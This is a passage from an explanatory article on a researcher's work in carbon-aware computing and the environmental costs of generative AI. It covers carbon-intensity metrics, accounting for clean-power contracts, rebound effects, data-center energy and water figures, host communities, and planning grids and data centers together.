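| Source of the next kilowatt-hour | Gas | Solar power that would go to waste |
| Marginal carbon intensity | 400 g/kWh | 0 g/kWh |

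A scheduler using the average would send a job to Grid A, and one using the marginal figure would send it to Grid B. Sukprasert and colleagues describe a similar conflict between Ontario, which runs mostly on nuclear and hydro power, and California, which sometimes has more solar and wind power than it can use. Ontario looks cleaner by the average, while California looks cleaner by the marginal figure.

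The researchers compared hourly data for 2022 from two companies, Electricity Maps and WattTime, across 65 regions. In 36 of the regions (55.4 percent), average and marginal carbon intensity were negatively correlated, meaning that one tended to fall when the other rose. Only 1.5 percent of regions had a strong positive correlation. When the same measure was used to schedule jobs and count emissions, delaying jobs cut emissions by 18 percent using average intensity and 11 percent using marginal intensity. But when the researchers scheduled jobs with one measure and counted emissions with the other, emissions rose.

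The marginal figure seems the better guide for a single job, because it estimates the emissions that running the job would add. It is less suitable for large, permanent loads. A new data center in California that ran day and night would soon use up the spare solar power, and gas plants would supply much of the rest. Sukprasert and her co-authors discuss such effects but did not simulate the grid, so their study shows that the measures disagree, but not which one leads to lower emissions.

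Researchers still disagree about how useful marginal carbon intensity is. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) accepts that it is better for judging the effect of moving work, but notes that it can only be estimated. It is also hard to predict. On the same weekday in two successive weeks of January 2023, average intensity followed a similar pattern while marginal intensity differed considerably. *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (2025) argues that the marginal figure is a poor metric both for carbon accounting and for making demand more flexible. *Ichnos+* (2026) calls marginal intensity preferable in theory for measuring shifts in demand, but notes that average intensity is easier to obtain and is the one used in emissions accounting.

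### Contracts for clean power

Another problem with average intensity is that two companies can claim the same clean electricity. Many large companies sign power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts with wind or solar farms. Under location-based accounting, everyone on a grid uses the same average regardless of these contracts. Market-based accounting lets the buyer claim the clean power, and everyone else must use the carbon intensity of the remaining electricity, known as the residual mix.

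Suppose a grid produces 40 megawatt-hours of solar power and 60 megawatt-hours of gas power, and the gas power emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Total emissions are 24 tonnes, an average of 240 grams per kilowatt-hour. If companies with contracts claim all the solar power, they report zero emissions. The other customers should then use the 400-gram figure for their 60 megawatt-hours, but public data services give them the 240-gram average. They therefore report 14.4 tonnes, leaving 9.6 tonnes unreported.

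*The Green Mirage* (2024), a study led by Diptyaroop Maji with Bashir and other colleagues, examined how this affects carbon-aware computing. It took existing schedulers that rely on location-based data and recalculated their savings for a customer with no contracts, assuming that other companies had claimed all the solar and wind power.

| Simulated method | Location-based saving | Market-based result |
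| --- | --- | --- |
| Sending web requests to cleaner regions, one day | up to 15.4% | up to 3.1% increase |
| Moving nightly jobs, California | 34.8% | 10.3% saving |
| Moving nightly jobs, Germany | 13.7% | up to 2.5% increase |
| CarbonScaler, average of five cloud regions | 29.2% | 9.9% saving |

The savings shrink because these schedulers select hours and places with plenty of solar and wind power, which is the power other companies have claimed. At midday in California, the location-based figure falls sharply, while the residual mix can stay carbon-intensive.

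The paper's headline figure, an overestimate of up to 55.1 percent, is the largest gap between the two calculations when the team applied CarbonScaler to more than 100 regions. The gap is in percentage points and averaged 11.9. The increase of just over 3 percent comes from one simulated day with three data centers. Both the 55.1 figure and the 3 percent increase are worst cases, because in most places companies have contracts for only part of the solar and wind power.

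The increases are also in reported emissions rather than physical ones. A contract does not change which power plant responds when a job starts, so the same job causes the same physical emissions under either method. The method changes who has to report them. Maji and colleagues do not recommend one method over the other, and the discrepancy would disappear if everyone used the same one.

The double counting does occur, though. Norway's electricity is about 99 percent renewable, but its generators sell so many renewable credits abroad that the residual mix is only 15 percent renewable. Customers in Norway can call their power almost carbon-free under one method while foreign buyers claim much of the same electricity under the other.

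A scheduler that used the residual mix from the start would avoid raising emissions by that measure, but it would save less. With all solar and wind power under contract, CarbonScaler's saving in California fell from 35.7 to 7.5 percent. In Ontario, which has little of either, it barely changed. The scheduler would also need the residual mix in real time, but when Maji and his co-authors wrote, even the best new hourly data came out 12 to 18 months late.

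## His argument about the climate costs of generative AI

Better schedulers and carbon figures can lower the emissions from each unit of computing, but they do not limit the total amount of computing. Bashir addressed this problem in a March 2024 paper with seven MIT colleagues, including Olivetti and Delimitrou. The paper was one of 27 in the first round of an MIT program on the effects of generative AI, according to the MIT Climate and Sustainability Consortium's *Considering the Environmental Impacts of Generative AI to Spark Responsible Development* (2024).

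Bashir, Donti and colleagues (2024), in *The Climate and Sustainability Implications of Generative AI*, begin with the rapid growth in demand for generative AI. They write that more efficient chips and models have not reduced AI's total energy use, because people use AI more. They argue that companies are investing in expected benefits that nobody has weighed against the environmental costs. They conclude that each application of generative AI needs a benefit–cost evaluation while changing course is still fairly easy. They also blame weak regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, which called for companies to account for AI's emissions but set no limit on them.

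The paper calls a halt to development "impractical" and recommends "slow urgency", the writer Bayo Akomolafe's phrase for a more deliberate pace. Bashir made this more concrete in October 2025, saying in the MIT Climate and Sustainability Consortium's *Consequences and Benefits of Gen-AI on Climate and Where We're Headed* that companies could match new data centers with renewable power if they spread construction over more than two or three years. That would work only if clean power grew faster than other demand for it. If electric cars and heat pumps took all the new supply, a data center that opened five years later would still run partly on gas.

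### How fast demand is growing

The paper reports that North American data center capacity under construction rose from 2,688 megawatts at the end of 2022 to 5,341 megawatts a year later. MIT's news article about the paper, Zewe (2025), in *Explained*, mistakenly presents these figures as the power requirements of all North American data centers, which implies that total demand doubled when only construction did.

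The paper's global figures for data center electricity use are not all comparable. They are 194 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2010, 204 in 2018 and 460 in 2022, a rise of 125 percent from 2018 to 2022. The 2022 figure comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and includes cryptocurrencies, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). For data centers alone, International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2024* gives 240–340 TWh in 2022, which would put growth since 2018 between 18 and 67 percent. Even this comparison is rough, because published estimates for 2018 ranged from about 200 to more than 900 TWh, as Bashir and his co-authors point out.

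Growth has since sped up. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* put data center consumption at 415 TWh in 2024. In April 2026, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, also from the IEA, estimated 485 TWh for 2025 and projected 950 TWh for 2030. Consumption rose 17 percent in 2025, and 50 percent at data centers that focus on AI. So the first premise holds, but the highest forecasts were too high. Zewe wrote that consumption would approach 1,050 TWh in 2026 (the article says terawatts), the top of the IEA's range. Another year of 17 percent growth would bring data centers to about 570 TWh, not counting cryptocurrencies.

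### Rebound and the Jevons paradox

The rebound effect is the part of an expected efficiency saving that is lost because use grows. Suppose a service becomes twice as efficient. If people use it no more than before, its energy use falls by half. If they use it 50 percent more, energy use falls by only a quarter, so half the expected saving is lost and the rebound is 50 percent. If they use it three times as much, energy use rises by half and the rebound is 200 percent. A rebound above 100 percent is called the Jevons paradox, in which a more efficient technology consumes more in total.

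This calculation counts only the growth that the efficiency gain caused. If use would have tripled anyway, the efficiency gain cut the increase in energy use from 200 percent to 50 percent.

The 2024 paper cites rebound and the Jevons paradox to explain why efficiency has not reduced AI's energy use, but its figures for 2010–2018 are weak evidence for this. Data center capacity grew sixfold while energy use rose by about 5 percent (the paper gives 6). At 2010 efficiency, the extra capacity would have raised consumption to more than 1,100 TWh. Even if cheaper computing had caused all the growth in capacity, the rebound would have been about 106 percent, just above the 100 percent threshold for a Jevons paradox. Some of the growth surely had other causes, such as smartphones and streaming video, so the actual rebound was probably below 100 percent.

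The newer evidence is more favorable to Bashir. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for each AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet total consumption keeps rising. Major AI providers reported that their active users tripled in a year, and many of those users have moved to video, reasoning and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. Some of these uses are affordable only because computing became cheaper, which is a rebound effect, while others exist because the models can do more. Nobody has separated the two causes, so it is safe to say that efficiency gains have not cut AI's total energy use, but not that they have raised it.

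Bashir and his co-authors list carbon-aware computing, his own field, among the efficiency measures that they say cannot solve the problem alone. They cite CarbonScaler and the paper that led to Ecovisor.

### The benefit–cost framework

The proposed evaluation borrows from life cycle assessment, the standard method for adding up a product's impacts from raw materials to disposal. An analyst first sets boundaries, including the unit of comparison and the effects to count. The analyst then describes what people did before generative AI, as a baseline, and develops scenarios for what might change. Next, the analyst collects data, keeping training separate from everyday use.

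The paper's example compares an ordinary Google search with an imaginary AI tool, SearchAId. The impact of computing includes the energy, carbon and water for each query, a share of the energy, carbon and water for training or indexing, and a share of the impact of making the hardware. To measure the benefit, the analyst can compare the quality of answers from the same number of queries or count how many queries a person needs to get an equally good answer. The comparison also includes wider effects, such as lost jobs and competition for electricity.

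The paper gives no numbers for this example, but invented ones show how much the boundaries matter:

| | Ordinary search | AI search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per query | 0.3 Wh | 1.2 Wh |
| Queries needed for a good answer | 6 | 1 |
| Energy per answer | 1.8 Wh | 1.2 Wh |
| Questions a person asks each day | 1 | 2 |
| Energy per day | 1.8 Wh | 2.4 Wh |

The AI tool looks four times worse per query and a third better per answer, but a third worse per day because its convenience leads people to ask more questions. The daily comparison also omits the value of the extra answer, which energy figures can't measure. The framework has no common unit for weighing that value against carbon or a lost job. Bashir and his co-authors acknowledge that a perfect framework may never emerge, and they offer theirs as a starting point. It is a good checklist for an assessment, but a regulator could not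 yet use it to approve or reject anything.

### What he told the press

In 2025, reporters often quoted Bashir on AI's energy use in articles that mixed his comparisons with figures from other sources. One example is CBS News' *Using Generative AI a lot?*, an interview from his time at MIT.

| Figure | What it compares | Who gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 or 8 times the energy | A generative AI training cluster and a typical computing workload | Bashir, in Zewe's article |
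| Up to 10 times the power | An AI data center and a normal one | Bashir, to CBS News |
| 5 times the electricity | A ChatGPT query and a simple web search | Unnamed researchers, in Zewe's article |
| 10 times the energy | A search with an AI model and a simple web search | The CBS News reporter |

Bashir's two figures describe equipment and buildings. Neither gives the energy used per answer, because an AI data center that draws ten times the power may also do far more than ten times the work. The reporter's tenfold figure resembles an older IEA comparison, which S&P Global reported as 0.3 watt-hours for a Google search and 2.9 for a ChatGPT request. Epoch AI, an outside research group, concluded in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (February 2025) that about 3 watt-hours per request was roughly ten times too high. Its own figure is an estimate, not a company's measurement.

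According to Zewe, Bashir said that data centers need an estimated two liters of cooling water per kilowatt-hour, which also looks high as a general average. According to Santos Filho (2026), in *Data Centers*, AWS reported 0.12 liters for 2025 and Microsoft 0.27. Those are the companies' own global averages, and a site that cools by evaporation in a hot, dry place could use much more.

Bashir was milder about personal responsibility than some of the coverage. He told CBS News that making users feel guilty "is not the right approach", although he saw a case for "judicious use of resources". The article's closing advice, to use generative AI only when absolutely necessary, is the reporter's. Bashir put more of the responsibility on companies. He told *Wired*, as quoted by MIT News, that companies try to answer as fast as possible so that users do not leave for another tool, and that speed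 has a large effect on energy use. The need for fast answers also prevents chatbot requests from being delayed until cleaner electricity is available, so his own scheduling methods are of little use for them.

### Fossil fuels

Bashir's most consistent public claim is that fossil fuels supply most of AI's new electricity. He told Zewe in January 2025 that fossil fuels would have to provide most of the power for new data centers because companies were building them so quickly. In October he said fossil-fuel generators were already meeting most of the new demand. MIT News also quotes him telling the Associated Press that "most of the new data centers are being powered by fossil fuels".

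Much of the 2026 evidence from the United States supports the same conclusion. The Next Web's *AI has triggered the biggest gas-plant building boom in history* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reported in July that AI had set off a record boom in gas plants and that utilities, plant owners and the federal government were pushing to keep old coal plants open. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, found that more data center companies were planning their own power plants, many of which would burn gas. But only about a fifth of the American projects with onsite gas that the IEA tracks by satellite had started clearing land or building.

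The claim is less certain worldwide. The IEA expects renewables and natural gas to lead in meeting the new demand because they are cheap and available. Whether the claim holds also depends on whether one counts companies' contracts for wind and solar power.

### The case that the concern is overstated

Critics of the alarm about AI argue first that a single prompt uses little energy. Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, assumes 0.3 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, about as much as a Google search used in 2009. At 50 queries a day, that comes to 5.5 kilowatt-hours a year, which an average American home uses in less than five hours. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, also finds that a query uses less than many people fear. The IEA calculates that answering all the world's conventional searches with simple AI text would take less than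 4 TWh a year, under 1 percent of what data centers use, so search, the 2024 paper's main example, is a small part of the problem.

The global totals are also modest by some measures. The IEA projects that emissions associated with data centers will double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, but will make up only about 2 percent of the power sector's total. The agency also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what it expects data centers to use in 2030.

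If those savings materialized, AI could easily save more energy than it uses. But the IEA's estimate assumes that industries overcome the barriers to using AI, and Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes how far they are from doing so. The estimate also doesn't separate generative AI from other AI, so it doesn't show how much generative AI would contribute to the savings. Bashir said in October 2025 that AI's proven climate uses, such as managing power grids, mostly rely on older methods, while generative AI's benefits were "more hypothetical". Major providers' revenue grew fivefold in a year, which shows that generative AI is useful to customers but not that it benefits the climate.

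Masley treats personal use and global use as separate questions, and the argument about prompts applies only to personal use. Bashir is concerned with global use, so they disagree less than it seems. The pace of data center construction can be a problem, especially for people living nearby, even if no one needs to feel guilty about using a chatbot.

### Host communities

*The Cloud Next Door* (2025), a short conference paper led by Wacuka Ngata and co-written by Bashir and colleagues, reports early results from a study of Northern Virginia, which has more than 450 data centers. Its two noise readings, taken with a smartphone app in the town of Ashburn, were 28.0 decibels in a neighborhood 200 feet from a data center and 22.3 decibels in one two miles away.

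Santos Filho shows that these readings prove very little. They are time-weighted averages, which spread the noise over an eight-hour working day, so a short recording gives a low number. Fifteen minutes of steady noise at 43 decibels averages 28 decibels over the day. The paper does not report how long each recording lasted. If one ran for 15 minutes and the other for 4, identical noise at the two sites would produce the whole difference between the readings. The complaint is common, however. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) notes that people living near data centers describe a constant hum or drone, but that studies seldom report it with standard measures.

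The rest of the evidence in *The Cloud Next Door* comes mainly from other sources. In Loudoun County, more than 6.8 percent of homes in a Bloomberg study had at least one month in which electrical distortion exceeded 8 percent, a level that can damage appliances. Data centers account for less than 0.5 percent of the area's workforce. Virginia's legislative auditors forecast that data center growth will add $37 to a monthly household electricity bill by 2040. The early interviews were mostly with residents and environmental groups, so they help identify people's concerns but can't establish how common those concerns are.

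Bashir said in October 2025 that households' electricity rates were rising to pay for grid upgrades. That can happen, but it isn't inevitable. The IEA explains that a large, steady customer can lower prices on a grid with spare capacity by sharing the grid's fixed costs, and that regulators decide who pays for upgrades.

More broadly, Santos Filho objects that results from Virginia do not transfer to places like Brazil, where renewables supplied 86.8 percent of electricity in 2025. But one of his own examples supports the case for local studies. At a 300-megawatt data center under construction in Ceará, even the higher estimate of water use is far below the limit in a new Brazilian tax program. That limit measures efficiency, however, and does not show whether the local aquifer has enough water. Federal prosecutors and public defenders sued in September 2026 to delay the data center's opening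 because nearby communities depend on wells and the area has a history of water scarcity.

### Designing data centers and grids together

Bashir returned to power grids, his first subject, in *From Barrier to Bridge* (May 2026). He and his co-authors, Rob Sherwood of the Australian company SwitchDin and Le Xie and Minlan Yu of Harvard, argue that AI companies and utilities must plan together. The paper lists Bashir's affiliation as MIT.

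Grids rely on load diversity, which means that customers' demand peaks at different times, as it does for the tasks on Google's servers. Homes whose separate peaks add up to 200 megawatts may never draw more than 100 together. Training a large AI model removes this advantage because tens of thousands of chips compute and pause in unison, so demand can change by hundreds of megawatts in seconds. The size of the sites makes this worse, since a single 10-gigawatt campus would draw the equivalent of 39 percent of New England's peak demand.

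The paper's main real-world example is from July 2024, when data centers in Northern Virginia drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid within seconds. The incident shows how dangerous a sudden loss of demand can be, but a transmission line fault triggered it, so it is not evidence that training jobs have destabilized a grid.

Data centers already have batteries and software that can smooth short swings, but the batteries cannot cover a shortage that lasts for hours. Bashir and his co-authors propose shared forecasts of computing demand every five years, standard ways for the two sides to exchange data and control signals, and prices that charge each customer for the grid costs it causes. They also want utilities to pay more for flexibility. Current programs typically pay $30–50 a year for each kilowatt a customer agrees to cut when supplies are short. Bashir and his co-authors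 dismiss this as "a few thousand dollars", but for a one-gigawatt campus it comes to $30–50 million a year, which is still small compared with the billions a company might expect from a new model.

The authors conclude that AI training clusters have no incentive to offer flexibility, but some data centers have found one. In March 2026, Google announced agreements with five American utilities covering a gigawatt of reduced demand, according to the references in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). These agreements do not show that a company would interrupt its most valuable training run.

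The 2024 paper asked whether the benefits of each use of AI justified its harms, while *From Barrier to Bridge* assumes AI will keep growing and looks for ways to accommodate that growth. It cites a Duke University estimate that the existing American grid could serve about 100 gigawatts of new demand without new power plants if large customers cut back for a few hours a year. By the 2024 paper's reasoning, this is another efficiency gain that could speed up AI's growth. The grid would need fewer new gas plants, but the existing ones would run for more hours.
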